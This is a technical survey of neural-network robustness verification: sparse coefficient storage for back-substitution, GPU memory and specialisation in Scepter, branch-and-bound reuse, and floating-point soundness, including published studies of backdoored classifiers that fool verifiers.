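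Windows therefore reduce the largest matrix in this network from 17.2 to 4.4 GB, roughly a factor of four, compared with a factor of 114 for a single convolution. A full analysis must also store both directions, the matrix under construction and interval coefficients, which brings the total to about 35 GB. This is more than the 16 GB on the GPU that Müller and colleagues used, so the verifier would have to skip stable neurons or process the rows in groups.

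### Residual blocks

Each block in a residual network adds the outputs of two branches. One branch usually contains two or more convolutions, and the other passes the values on unchanged or through a single small convolution. The graph definition covers this case, since a neuron at the exit of the block has edges from both branches. Its first dependence set is the union of its sets in the two branches.

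GPUPoly back-substitutes through each branch of a residual block separately, using the convolution step above, and gets two coefficient matrices over the layer where the branches began. It must add these entry by entry before going further back, so that contributions to the same neuron can cancel.

The two windows usually differ in size, so the verifier has to align them before adding. The GPUPoly paper leaves out the details, but they follow from the start positions. Consider a block that halves the image, as in ResNet18. Branch A has a 3 × 3 convolution with stride 2 followed by one with stride 1, both with one position of padding. Branch B is a single 1 × 1 convolution with stride 2. For a neuron at position q of the exit:

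```
branch A:   q−1 … q+1     after the stride-1 convolution   (width 3)
            2q−3 … 2q+3   after the stride-2 convolution   (width 7)
branch B:   2q … 2q       after the 1 × 1 convolution      (width 1)
```

The single position from branch B belongs in the middle of the window from branch A, three places from its start. This shift doesn't depend on q, because both branches must have the same accumulated stride for their outputs to line up. The verifier can therefore pad the smaller window with zeros once and add the two arrays for all rows together. The sum is the size of the larger window, so a shortcut never widens the window beyond what the convolutional branch requires.

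Residual blocks need some extra memory. While the verifier works back through one branch, it must also keep the other branch's matrix, which has either already been carried back to the block's entry or is still at its exit. Peak memory is therefore up to three matrices per direction instead of two.

### Windows, patches and blocks

GPUPoly's windows are one of several ways to store this structure. In the Scepter paper, Singh and colleagues point out that auto_LiRPA's convolutional patches, GPUPoly's dependence sets and the IVAN library's neuron-by-neuron ReLU coefficients are different data structures that exploit similar patterns. The systems differ mainly in which architectures they cover and how much of the repetition they store.

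GPUPoly writes each row's window into a dense array and runs its own GPU routines on it for fully connected, convolutional and residual layers. Müller and colleagues wrote these routines partly because standard libraries cannot round in the way floating-point soundness requires.

auto_LiRPA accepts any computation that a user defines in PyTorch, a much wider class than GPUPoly's. MATLAB's interface to α,β-CROWN, which gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, exposes the choice of storage as an option. According to MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the default setting, "patches", is efficient but may not support all architectures, while the alternative, "matrix", is slow but supports more of them. The restriction probably arises because operations that mix distant positions don't preserve windows. A user who has to switch to "matrix" should expect memory use closer to the dense estimate.

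Neuton's format, g-BCSR (generalized block compressed sparse representation), is the most general of the three. It treats the coefficients as one large matrix with a column for every neuron in the network and divides this matrix into blocks that match the layers. A g-BCSR tensor consists of a background value, a list of non-overlapping blocks with their starting positions, and the tensor's full shape. Every entry outside the blocks has the background value. Each block stores a compact core of numbers and a rule that maps the core to positions in the block.

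The types of block that matter most for back-substitution are:

| Block type | Where it arises | What it stores | Size for the 65,536-neuron layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stencil | weights of a convolution | the filter, once | 147 KB |
| Diagonal | slopes of a ReLU layer | one number per neuron | 262 KB |
| Window | coefficients after a ReLU step | one window per row | 151 MB |
| Dense | fully connected layers, or anything without a simpler pattern | every entry | 17.2 GB |

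The stencil is 1,024 times smaller than the window because a convolution uses the same filter at all 1,024 image positions. In the one-dimensional example, the bounds of y over r form a stencil of three numbers (1, 2, 1). Multiplying it by the diagonal block of ReLU slopes gives a window block with nine numbers, and then back-substituting through the first convolution gives a window block with 15.

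GPUPoly can hard-code this sequence, but Neuton runs any user-specified analysis, so it has to work out the sparsity pattern of each result during the run. When it adds two tensors, such as the coefficients from two residual branches, it first finds groups of overlapping blocks. If the blocks in a group differ along at most one dimension, it splits them into smaller blocks. Otherwise, it merges them into one larger block. Merging is simpler but can produce nearly dense blocks, and Singh and colleagues describe the best choice between splitting and merging as an open problem. A block that overlaps only background values in the other tensor often needs no computation, since adding zero leaves the block unchanged and multiplying by zero removes it. The paper proves that every operation on the format gives the same result as its dense counterpart, so the format doesn't affect the bounds.

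Blocks and patches appear to save about the same amount of memory. On the largest convolutional CIFAR-10 network in the Neuton tests, Neuton's DeepPoly analysis peaked at 21.3 GB and auto_LiRPA's at 24.0 GB for a batch of 10 images. Over six networks, auto_LiRPA needed 1.16 times as much memory as Neuton on average, and IVAN needed 2.13 times as much. These runs used a CPU.

Neuton's flexibility slows it down somewhat. It ran DeepPoly at 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA, and Singh and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the overhead of sparse tensor operations and partly to the stopping conditions that the generated code checks at every step. Scepter removes much of this overhead by working out the sparsity patterns before the run.

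Comparisons from 2021 predate some of these improvements. That year, Müller and colleagues argued that verifiers built on PyTorch or TensorFlow could not exploit DeepPoly's sparsity. In more recent GPU tests by Singh and colleagues, Scepter ran DeepPoly on average 5.69 times as fast as auto_LiRPA and 6.57 times as fast as GPUPoly, which suggests auto_LiRPA is now at least close to GPUPoly in speed.

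### Why general sparse formats fit poorly

Numerical libraries offer formats for matrices with many zeros. COO stores a row index, a column index and a value for each non-zero entry. CSR stores a column index and a value for each non-zero entry, plus a marker for where each row begins. These formats suit irregular patterns, but here a window's start and width determine the position of every coefficient in the window.

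CSR and COO store indices that take more memory than the coefficients. The 151 MB window matrix has 37.7 million coefficients, and with 4-byte indices it would take about 302 MB in CSR and about 453 MB in COO. Both formats would also store each filter weight 1,024 times in the convolution's own weight matrix.

Index lists also slow down the arithmetic. Processors work fastest when they apply one instruction to many neighbouring numbers at once (SIMD). With index lists, neighbouring coefficients in memory can belong to unrelated neurons, so the processor has to look up each position separately. The CPU version of DeepPoly stores its bounds as lists of neuron indices and coefficients, which Müller and colleagues consider unsuitable for SIMD.

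ERAN, the verification framework that includes the CPU version of DeepPoly, uses the same list format. When both ran DeepPoly on one image at a time, ERAN used 2.13 times as much memory as Neuton. The indices would explain a factor of two, although other differences between the programs may contribute.

BCSR, a block version of CSR, stores small dense blocks instead of indexing every entry, but all of its blocks must be the same size. Network layers differ in size, so BCSR has to cut them into equal pieces, which destroys the diagonal or convolutional pattern inside. These formats also treat missing entries as zero, whereas a verifier initialises unknown bounds to plus or minus infinity. Every entry in a tensor of infinite bounds must therefore be stored, and the format saves nothing.

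### Neuton without its block format

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of the format by running Neuton with and without it. They tested eight analyses on 32 networks with batches of 10 images and a limit of 200 seconds per run. Without the format, runs took 11.1 times as long on average, and 30 more of the 256 runs exceeded the time limit.

The slowdown varied widely between analyses. Interval analysis slowed down by a factor of 49, and by 130 to 157 on the largest convolutional networks, because without the stencil format Neuton has to multiply by full weight matrices that are almost entirely zero instead of only applying the filters. The analyses that use linear bounds, including DeepPoly, slowed down by a factor of only 2.7 to 3.8 on average.

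The smaller figures apply to back-substitution, but they probably understate the gain on large convolutional networks. Of the 32 networks, 18 are fully connected and so have no windows to exploit. Runs that timed out without the format also lower the average, whether the paper leaves them out or counts them as 200 seconds. The effect is clearer in memory use. Without the format, peak memory on six representative networks rose by a factor of 8.6, averaged over the runs that finished, and all eight analyses of the largest network ran out of memory.

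The ablation also covers the rewrite rules in Neuton's compiler. The most important rule substitutes a single matrix product for a sequence that copies two tensors, multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. Removing the rules made runs 26.4 times slower on average. The back-substitution analyses were affected most, running 32 times slower on average and using 31 to 130 times as much memory. Hand-written verifiers such as GPUPoly already use matrix products, so these results show how much efficiency the compiler has to recover from a specification written for single neurons, and are only weak evidence about the value of sparsity.

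## Managing GPU memory, transfers and repeated runs

Even when a verifier stores windows instead of dense matrices, full DeepPoly on ResNet18 can need about 53 GB for coefficients, which is more memory than many GPUs have. The rows of a coefficient matrix don't depend on each other, so the verifier can process them in groups.

### Processing rows in groups

When a matrix is too large for GPU memory, GPUPoly uses the same routine that removes the rows of stable neurons. Müller and colleagues describe copying a group of rows that fits in memory into a smaller matrix, back-substituting that matrix, and continuing with the next group.

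Grouping works because the verifier keeps only two numbers from each row, the bounds l and u, although the row may hold tens of thousands of coefficients during back-substitution. For a layer of 32,768 neurons, these bounds take 262 KB. Later passes need them only to choose the lines for the next ReLU layer.

The layer with the largest matrix in ResNet18 has 32,768 neurons with up to 33,856 coefficients each, or 135 KB per row in single precision. Storing two directions, two interval endpoints and up to three matrices inside a residual block multiplies this by 12, to 1.6 MB per row and 53 GB for the whole layer. The earlier estimate of 35 GB is lower because it includes only two matrices per direction. A GPU with 12 GB free can hold about 7,400 rows at a time, so the layer has to be processed in five groups.

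The number of multiply-adds stays the same, but every group repeats the fixed work of launching each step. Suppose, for illustration, that the arithmetic for this layer takes 2 seconds and the fixed work takes 10 milliseconds per group:

| Groups | Rows per group | Coefficient memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,768 | 53 GB | 2.01 s |
| 5 | 6,554 | 10.7 GB | 2.05 s |
| 50 | 656 | 1.1 GB | 2.5 s |
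| 500 | 66 | 0.1 GB | 7.0 s |

Using five groups cuts memory use by 80% and adds 2% to the time. With 500 groups, the fixed work takes longer than the arithmetic. In practice the slowdown would start earlier, because a 66-row matrix is too small to keep all of a GPU's processing units busy. The best choice is therefore the largest group that fits in memory with some margin.

Very large networks need many groups even on a large GPU. In VGG-16, which Scepter can analyse in full, a neuron in the last convolutional layer has up to 2.4 million coefficients over the first layer. These take up to 9.6 MB per direction, or 967 GB for all 100,352 neurons in the layer. The GPU in the Scepter tests had 80 GB of memory.

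Grouping doesn't shrink the weights. If these alone don't fit, the user needs several GPUs and a verifier that can spread matrices over them.

### Batch size and early release

Lowering the batch size reduces memory use in the same proportion as grouping rows. For a full analysis, the two also take about the same time, because halving the batch size or the group size doubles the number of launches per image.

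Lowering the batch size first is better for an analysis that skips stable neurons. Scepter refines the same neurons for every image in a batch, so a smaller batch also means fewer rows per image.

The verifier should also free each matrix as soon as it is no longer needed. Each step needs only the matrix it starts from and the one it produces, but a program keeps them all in memory if it holds references to them until the pass ends. In the ResNet18 pass above, leaving aside the shortcuts, nine matrices lie between the layer and the input. Together they have 130,579 coefficients per row, while the largest neighbouring pair has 62,080. Freeing matrices early roughly halves the memory for this pass, and it would save more in a deeper network.

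Singh and colleagues automate row groups and early release in Scepter. For each operation, Scepter checks whether computing on some of the rows gives the same result as computing on all of them and then selecting those rows. Entry-by-entry operations pass, as do matrix products that don't sum over the rows. A reshape that mixes rows with coefficients fails.

Scepter has to carry each group through the whole computation, from the large matrices to the concrete bounds, because reassembling the full result after one matrix product would take as much memory as before.

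Scepter also divides the rest of the program into consecutive sections. It goes through the operations in order, adds up the new memory each one allocates, and starts a new section when the sum would exceed a budget. It can free unused tensors between sections, but the compiler can't merge operations across a boundary. The budget doesn't cap peak memory, because the estimate leaves out data already on the GPU and temporary storage that the compiler creates, so users should set it well below the free memory.

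### Why the GPU sits idle

A program on the CPU puts operations in a queue, and the GPU runs them while the CPU prepares more. When the CPU needs a number that the GPU is still computing, the CPU has to wait for the result, copy it and decide what to do next. Once the GPU has finished the queued operations, it is idle until the next one arrives.

A verifier that accepts any architecture makes many such decisions. Before each matrix product in Neuton, the CPU works out which blocks of the two tensors overlap, which positions of the result can be non-zero, how to store the result and which GPU routine to call. It must also find out which coefficients are still non-zero, because Neuton uses this to choose the next neurons to substitute and to decide when to stop. Copying the data to the CPU may take almost no time, but the GPU still has to wait while the CPU decides what to do next.

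The timings in the Scepter paper show how large these fixed costs can be. Singh and colleagues ran DeepPoly on two versions of a small convolutional MNIST network, one in batches of 10 images and the other in batches of 100. The versions differ in training, which doesn't affect the cost of a full analysis. Multiplying the reported time per image by the batch size gives:

| System | 10 images | 100 images |
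|---|---|---|
| Neuton | 268 ms | 306 ms |
| auto_LiRPA | 27.6 ms | 41.0 ms |
| GPUPoly | 9.5 ms | 80.0 ms |
| Scepter | 4.4 ms | 8.1 ms |

Neuton takes 14% longer for ten times as many images, so arithmetic on the coefficients accounts for little of its running time. GPUPoly processes one image at a time, and its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of images.

A small batch slows verification less on a larger network. On this network, which has 3,604 neurons, Scepter took 5.4 times as long per image with a batch of 10 as with a batch of 100. On a CIFAR-10 network with 7,144 neurons, it took 1.6 times as long.

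### How Scepter moves the decisions out of the run

Scepter uses the fact that the architecture determines where coefficients can be non-zero. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the windows grow from width 3 to width 5 whatever the weights are, so a program can work out the widths before computing any coefficients.

Scepter therefore treats the layout of a tensor separately from its numbers. The layout consists of the shape, the positions of the blocks and their types. The procedure has six steps:

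1. The user fixes the analysis, the network architecture, the shapes of the input and the batch, and the number format.
2. Scepter rewrites the loops that depend on coefficients. Neuton substitutes neurons with non-zero coefficients and stops when none remain. Scepter instead follows the connections of the network and substitutes every neuron they lead to. Some of these neurons have a coefficient of zero, and replacing zero times a neuron leaves the bound unchanged.
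3. Scepter runs the program once on tensors that have a layout but no numbers. This run records the layout of every result and the number of times each loop repeats.
4. Scepter writes out the program again with one call per layer, every loop unrolled to its recorded length, and all sizes as constants.
5. It plans the memory and passes the code to `torch.compile`, the compiler in PyTorch, which merges operations into fewer GPU routines.
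6. For each verification run, the finished program receives the weights, the biases and the input region, and computes the bounds.

Only arithmetic remains during the run. The program computes the ReLU slopes from l and u, multiplies matrices, and selects the upper or lower line by the sign of each coefficient. The GPU makes this selection entry by entry, and the result doesn't change which operation comes next.

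The user can reuse the finished program with new weights, images and values of ε, so the PGD-trained and DiffAI-trained versions of ResNet18 could share one program. A different architecture or batch size requires a new program. With 1,000 images in batches of 64, the last batch has only 40 images, so the user has to pad it or prepare a second program.

Fixing the layout in advance can add a little unnecessary work. If all coefficients in a block turn out to be zero, a general program can drop the block, but Scepter keeps it because detecting this would require reading the coefficients.

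Singh and colleagues do not report how long steps 2 to 5 take. If this preparation takes P seconds, a general verifier takes T seconds per image and the specialised program takes t, then the specialised program makes up for the preparation time after P/(T − t) images. If P were one minute, this would take 16 images on the PGD-trained ResNet18, where Scepter's BoxPoly takes 5.0 seconds per image and auto_LiRPA's takes 8.9. It would take more than 800 images on the DiffAI-trained version, where Scepter takes 0.146 seconds per image and GPUPoly takes 0.218.

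Singh and colleagues prove that the specialised program returns the same bounds as the general one in exact arithmetic. The proof assumes that the loops satisfy certain conditions, for example, that replacing a neuron with coefficient zero gives zero. The prototype doesn't automatically check these conditions for every analysis a user might write. Anyone who specialises their own analysis should therefore compare the specialised program's bounds with the general program's on a few inputs.

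### Decisions that need the bounds

BoxPoly skips stable neurons, but the architecture doesn't determine which neurons are stable. The run without numbers in step 3 can't identify them because it has no bounds to compare with zero. Recording which neurons were skipped for one image wouldn't help either, because the next image may have different unstable neurons.

Scepter decides at run time which rows to refine, and specialises the work that follows. It prepares one program that refines a fixed number of rows at a time. During the run, the CPU reads the interval bounds, lists the unstable neurons and calls the program as often as necessary. The program receives the list of row numbers as ordinary data, so a different list changes the values in the tensors but not their layout.

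As a result, some copies from the GPU to the CPU remain. Scepter's BoxPoly makes a median of 5 copies per batch, compared with a median of 0 for its DeepPoly, but still far fewer than the 423 for auto_LiRPA's BoxPoly or the 700 for GPUPoly's.

### Copies, idle time and memory

Singh and colleagues profiled DeepPoly on an Nvidia A100. They counted the GPU as idle whenever it was not running a routine, copying data or initialising memory. The reductions below are geometric means over the networks they could profile with both systems.

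| Compared system | Copies GPU to CPU, against Scepter | Copies CPU to GPU, against Scepter | Reduction in idle time | Reduction in transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuton | 127 against 0 | 35 against 16 | 128 × | 2.34 × |
| auto_LiRPA | 281 against 0 | 77 against 16 | 14.2 × | 11.3 × |
| GPUPoly | 100 against 0 | 208 against 16 | 3.52 × | 2.69 × |
| IVAN | 6 against 0 | 41 against 14 | 2.74 × | 2.83 × |

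The copy counts are medians per batch. GPUPoly probably made one copy per image, since its count is 100 and most of the tested networks ran with batches of 100.

The number of copies does not predict GPU idle time well. auto_LiRPA makes more than twice as many copies to the CPU as Neuton, but Scepter's advantage in idle time over auto_LiRPA is only a ninth of its advantage over Neuton. How long the CPU works between GPU operations matters more. Neuton's results support this explanation, since its transfer time is only 2.34 times Scepter's but its idle time is 128 times as long.

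A 128-fold reduction in idle time speeds up the analysis by less than 128 times, because the GPU still has to do the arithmetic. If a GPU is idle for 90% of a run, removing all the idle time makes the run at most ten times faster. For the same reason, the gain over an efficient library shrinks on larger networks. Scepter's speedup for DeepPoly over auto_LiRPA falls from 8.5 times on small networks to 2 times on large ones. A user can check whether idle time is a problem by profiling a single batch. If the GPU is busy most of the time, a smaller matrix or fewer rows will help more than specialised code.

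Scepter also needs less memory. For DeepPoly, peak GPU memory averaged 3.14 times Scepter's with Neuton, 1.40 times with auto_LiRPA and 11.2 times with IVAN. These averages leave out networks on which the other system ran out of memory, so they understate the difference. GPUPoly was not compared because it processes single images while the others process batches.

For interval analysis, the memory use of auto_LiRPA and Scepter differs only by a factor of 1.01. This is expected if the savings come from coefficient matrices, since interval analysis has none.

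### Compilation alone makes things worse

Singh and colleagues tested whether applying `torch.compile` to an existing verifier gives the same benefit. They ran Neuton and Scepter on ten networks, with and without the compiler.

| | Interval analysis | CROWN-IBP | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedup from specialisation alone | 10.1 × | 25.1 × | 10.6 × |
| Further speedup from compiling the specialised code | 1.15 × | 1.45 × | 1.80 × |

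Compiling Neuton's general code made it at least 2.2 times slower in every configuration. The compiler records a sequence of tensor operations and then merges them, but it has to stop recording wherever ordinary Python code determines the next operation. Neuton's code had between 436 and 1,159 of these interruptions, called graph breaks, per network, so the compiler produced hundreds of tiny programs with little to merge in each. Scepter's code had no graph breaks.

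The compiler helps DeepPoly most, probably because merging can eliminate the large temporary matrices that back-substitution creates. Most of the speedup still comes from moving the decisions out of the run, so a developer who can't use Scepter could start by removing checks on coefficient values from the backward loop, then try the compiler.

### Reusing hidden-layer bounds across subproblems

Repeated runs matter most when one analysis can't prove the requirement. A verifier can then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones and analyses each separately. It can divide the input region, or it can pick an unstable neuron h and treat the cases h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0 separately. The neuron's ReLU is linear in each case, so it needs no approximation. The verifier splits any subproblem it still can't prove, so the number of subproblems can grow exponentially.

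Fully analysing every subproblem would repeat all the passes for the hidden layers. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by reusing hidden-layer bounds. This is sound because each subproblem covers only part of the original region, so bounds that hold for the whole region also hold for that part.

The saving is large. In the network with 784 inputs and six hidden layers of 500 neurons, a full analysis takes 2,246 million multiply-adds per direction, and the pass from the output takes 16.4 million. For 10,000 subproblems:

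```
all bounds again each time:   10,000 · 2,246 million              =  22.5 trillion
hidden bounds reused:         2,246 million + 10,000 · 16.4 million  =  0.17 trillion
```

Reuse reduces computation by a factor of about 135 here. It also saves memory, because the largest coefficient matrix shrinks from 500 rows to 10, so the verifier can process about 50 times as many subproblems in one batch, which keeps the GPU busy.

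The disadvantage is that the reused bounds are looser than they could be. Take the neuron g = r1 + r2 − 1 from the comparison with CROWN-IBP, followed by a ReLU that produces the output. DeepPoly bounds g to [−1, 2] and the output to at most 2, while the true maximum is 1. Now consider the subproblem h1 ≤ 0, in which r1 = 0:

```
reused bounds, g in [−1, 2]:      output  ≤  (2/3)·(g + 1)  ≤  (2/3)·(0.5·h2 + 1)  ≤  1.33
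new bounds, g in [−1, 1]:         output  ≤   0.5·(g + 1)   ≤   0.5·(0.5·h2 + 1)   ≤  1
```

Suppose the output must stay below 1.2. New bounds prove this in this subproblem, but with reused bounds the verifier has to split once more, on the sign of g. The output is 0 if g ≤ 0, and it equals g, which is at most 1, if g ≥ 0. The other half of the original problem, h1 ≥ 0, needs further splits with either set of bounds.

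Recomputing bounds after a split only helps for layers later than the split neuron's, because the relaxations in earlier layers haven't changed. Reusing old bounds therefore loses the most when the split is near the input, since it then affects the most later layers.

### Other information a verifier can carry over

More recent work tries to recover some of the lost precision without running full passes. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) uses linear constraints to tighten hidden-layer bounds during the search, because loose bounds lead to deeper branching and longer verification times. It reports up to 96% fewer subproblems and more verified properties on benchmarks from the verification competition.

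A verifier that solves 96% fewer subproblems saves time only if each one takes less than 25 times as long as before. In the six-layer network, a full analysis takes 137 times as much computation as a pass from the output, so recomputing every hidden bound by back-substitution wouldn't save time even with that reduction. The refinement has to use much less computation than a full analysis. The 96% reduction is also the best case, so the typical limit is lower than 25 times.

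Verified subproblems contain useful information too. In an ordinary search, nothing passes from a finished branch to the unfinished ones. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) turns each success into a constraint for the rest of the search. Suppose the verifier has proved the requirement for h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≤ 0. Let z1 and z2 be 1 if the corresponding ReLU is active and 0 if it is not. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy

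```
z1 + (1 − z2)  ≤  1
```

because it can't have the first ReLU active and the second inactive at the same time. Such constraints are valid in every subproblem and can tighten its relaxation. How much they help varies. If a subproblem already assumes h1 ≤ 0, then z1 = 0 and the constraint holds automatically. If it assumes h1 ≥ 0, the constraint forces the second ReLU to be active and settles another neuron without any back-substitution.

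*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) reuses information across queries that perturb different sets of input features, because many of these queries need similar splits. The verifier saves the constraints of unresolved subproblems, and a later query starts its search from these instead of from the undivided problem. This usually speeds up verification considerably, but it can slow it down when the saved list becomes too long, so the method limits the list's size and reuses it only under certain conditions.

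### Reusing the program across subproblems

Splitting the input region suits networks with few inputs, such as controllers. For an image with 3,072 values, halving the range of one value barely changes the bounds, and halving every range once would create 2^3072 regions. Controllers are also usually small, so the fixed work on the CPU takes up a large share of each analysis. Every subregion uses the same network, so Scepter can run the same specialised program on all of them.

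Singh and colleagues tested this on two benchmarks from the verification competition. They used the same splitting procedure and settings throughout, and computed the DeepPoly bounds with either Scepter or auto_LiRPA. The lsnc_relu benchmark has 80 properties about the stability of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. Cersyve has 36 problems about safety certificates for nine control systems.

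| Benchmark | Time limit | Solved with Scepter | Solved with auto_LiRPA | Speedup on problems both solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc_relu | 25 s | 80 of 80 | 12 of 80 | 5.94 × |
| Cersyve | 100 s | 33 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 3.37 × |

On lsnc_relu, Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million subregions per second, 5.42 times as many as auto_LiRPA. It proved 68 properties that auto_LiRPA could not prove within the time limit.

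The two benchmarks show how much such a result depends on the time limit. Halving every subregion again doubles the work, so a speedup of 5.42 allows between two and three more rounds of halving in the same time. On lsnc_relu, this was enough to solve 68 properties that auto_LiRPA narrowly failed to solve within the limit. On Cersyve, both systems solved most problems well within the limit, and the faster one solved only one more.

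Scepter solved all 80 lsnc_relu problems within 19 seconds, 6 seconds under the limit. Singh and colleagues don't state whether the times include preparing the specialised program. If the times exclude preparation and it takes longer than 6 seconds, the slowest properties would miss the limit when a user verifies only one property. A user who verifies many properties of the same network prepares the program only once, so the preparation time hardly matters.

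## Keeping the bounds sound under floating-point rounding

The methods described so far assume exact addition and multiplication. But computers store numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, so they round the result of almost every operation. A proof of robustness depends on the sign of a lower bound, and rounding errors can make a slightly negative bound come out positive.

Single precision keeps 24 binary digits. Just above 16,777,216 (2^24) it can represent only even numbers, so 16,777,217 rounds back to 16,777,216. The result of a sum then depends on the order of the additions:

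```
(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216  =  0
(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1  =  1
```

Double precision, with 53 binary digits, gives 1 in both cases, but the same thing happens there at 2^53.

Parallel hardware splits a long sum into parts and adds up the partial results. The grouping depends on the hardware, the software library and the batch size. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built an MNIST digit classifier that contains sums like the one above and gives different answers when the results of those sums change. On one GPU, with the same library, it classified 0.11% of the test images correctly when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% in batches of 10.

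### Three kinds of soundness

Rounding affects a proof in two places: in the verifier's own computation, and in the network when someone runs it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, treats the two separately. A claim that a verifier is sound can therefore have three meanings:

| Soundness | What the proof covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In exact arithmetic | an exact network, if the verifier also computes exactly | the proof for Scepter |
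| Against rounding in the verifier | an exact network, although the verifier rounds | interval arithmetic with directed rounding |
| For the network as executed | the rounded outputs that the network really produces | what GPUPoly aims for |

The proof for Scepter by Singh and colleagues holds only in exact arithmetic. In floating point, Scepter's specialised program and a general one may add the same terms in different orders and return slightly different bounds. The proof does not limit how far either result can be from the exact one.

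Full floating-point soundness requires accounting for rounding errors in both the verifier and the network it verifies. A verifier that computes with exact fractions removes its own rounding errors, but its proof still doesn't cover the rounding that occurs when the network runs in floating point.

### How GPUPoly protects its bounds

Müller and colleagues replace every coefficient in GPUPoly's linear bounds with an interval that contains the exact coefficient. The basic operation of a back-substitution step multiplies a coefficient by a weight w and adds the product to a running sum. With intervals, according to Murray's description of the source code, it becomes:

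```
p = a_low · w        q = a_high · w            (both rounded to nearest)

sum_low   =  round_down( sum_low  + next_below(min(p, q)) )
sum_high  =  round_up(   sum_high + next_above(max(p, q)) )
```

The minimum and maximum are needed because a negative weight swaps the ends of the interval. Directed rounding, which rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, keeps the exact sum inside the interval however many additions follow.

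The functions next_below and next_above move a product to the neighbouring representable number, which widens the interval further to account for the network's own rounding. When a network multiplies a weight w by a value x in single precision, it gets w·x·(1 + δ), where δ is at most 2^−24 in size, unless the result is extremely close to zero. This is the same as multiplying x exactly by a slightly different weight, so a slightly wider interval covers it. Müller and colleagues take the technique from a 2004 paper by Antoine Miné on detecting run-time errors in programs.

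Applying these rules to the sum from the beginning shows the effect of each one:

| Order in the verifier | Ordinary rounding | Directed rounding | With widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 0 | [0, 2] | [−3, 5] |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | [1, 1] | about [−2, 4] |

The exact result is 1, and directed rounding gives an interval that contains it in both rows. In the second row, however, that interval is [1, 1], which excludes the 0 that a network computes if it adds in the other order. The widened interval includes 0.

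Standard matrix libraries can't perform this computation. They round every operation to the nearest floating-point number, whereas GPUPoly must round the two ends of each interval in opposite directions and perform an extra step between the multiplication and the addition. Müller and colleagues therefore wrote their own multiply-add operation and used Cutlass, a library of templates for GPU matrix code, only to divide the work into tiles.

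They estimate that interval arithmetic takes twice the memory and more than twice the floating-point operations. Multiplying an interval by a plain weight and adding the product to a running sum takes two multiplications and two additions instead of one of each, plus the comparisons and the widening. Multiplying two intervals takes four multiplications.

Intervals also reduce precision. Back-substitution gives tight bounds because coefficients with opposite signs cancel, but the widths of their intervals always add. If two coefficients both lie in [0.5 − e, 0.5 + e], their difference lies in [−2e, 2e]. Over many layers, the widths can become large compared with the coefficients.

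### What goes wrong without protection

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs that MIPVerify had wrongly declared safe. MIPVerify is a complete verifier that relies on a commercial double-precision optimiser. They tested small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Their search starts from an image for which MIPVerify proves robustness and darkens it until the proof only just succeeds. It then finds the image in the verified region that comes closest to changing the label, and randomly perturbs its pixel values by about 10^−7 until the network's rounding errors flip the label.

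Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch on 32 images from each of two datasets, and found a misclassified image in 82 of the 320 cases. The fast Winograd algorithm on a GPU, which has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these, and ordinary matrix multiplication on the same GPU accounted for 8.

CROWN did better in the same test because its bounds are looser. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so there were no borderline cases for rounding to change. Loose bounds no longer help when an attacker can choose the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron that never becomes active in exact arithmetic but whose input comes as close to zero as possible. CROWN declared the network robust, but all five implementations misclassified some input in the region.

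*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) exploits rounding inside the verifier. According to Szász and colleagues, it hides a backdoor in a network in a way that causes numerical errors in the optimisation program. When Szász and colleagues ran several verifiers on this network, MIPVerify and two others that include an optimisation step missed the backdoor, but DeepPoly and β-CROWN in double precision did not falsely prove the network robust.

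The α,β-CROWN verifier and the auto_LiRPA library behind it appear to have no protection against rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic in the network and in their own computation. Müller and colleagues state that the CROWN-IBP implementation they tested, which builds on auto_LiRPA, is not floating-point sound. Szász and colleagues, however, say that CROWN-type verifiers correctly bound the exact network despite rounding. Murray's description fits better, because auto_LiRPA relies on PyTorch's matrix operations, which round to nearest.

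Ordinary networks seem at much less risk than manipulated ones. Murray tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and bounds how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes. On three ordinarily trained networks, a search at the usual perturbation sizes found no wrong certificate. Murray then added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer.

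In exact arithmetic, this change makes almost no difference, but in single precision it increases the rounding errors in the output by about six orders of magnitude. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 images. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same was true of 204 certified images for a Fashion MNIST network and 370 for a CIFAR-10 network.

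### Bounds for one precision or order don't cover another

Szász and colleagues tested whether verifiers notice behaviour that appears only in some environments. They added a detector neuron to an MNIST network trained for robustness. The neuron computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 or a similar sum, and depending on the result, the network either works normally or changes its predictions.

None of the ten verifier configurations tested detected the backdoor triggered by floating-point precision. Nine of them computed in double precision and verified the network as robust on images that it misclassifies in single precision. The tenth, β-CROWN in single precision, failed on a network that misbehaves only in double precision.

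All ten configurations handled the easiest detector for the order of additions. DeepPoly, DeepZ and two verifiers built on them also handled the next, but the other six didn't. The hardest detector adds 512 ones, then adds 2^24, and finally subtracts 2^24. From left to right this gives 512, but if 2^24 comes first, the ones are lost to rounding and the result is 0. None of the verifiers handled this detector. This failure is weaker evidence of practical risk, because none of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried added the terms in an order that triggered the detector.

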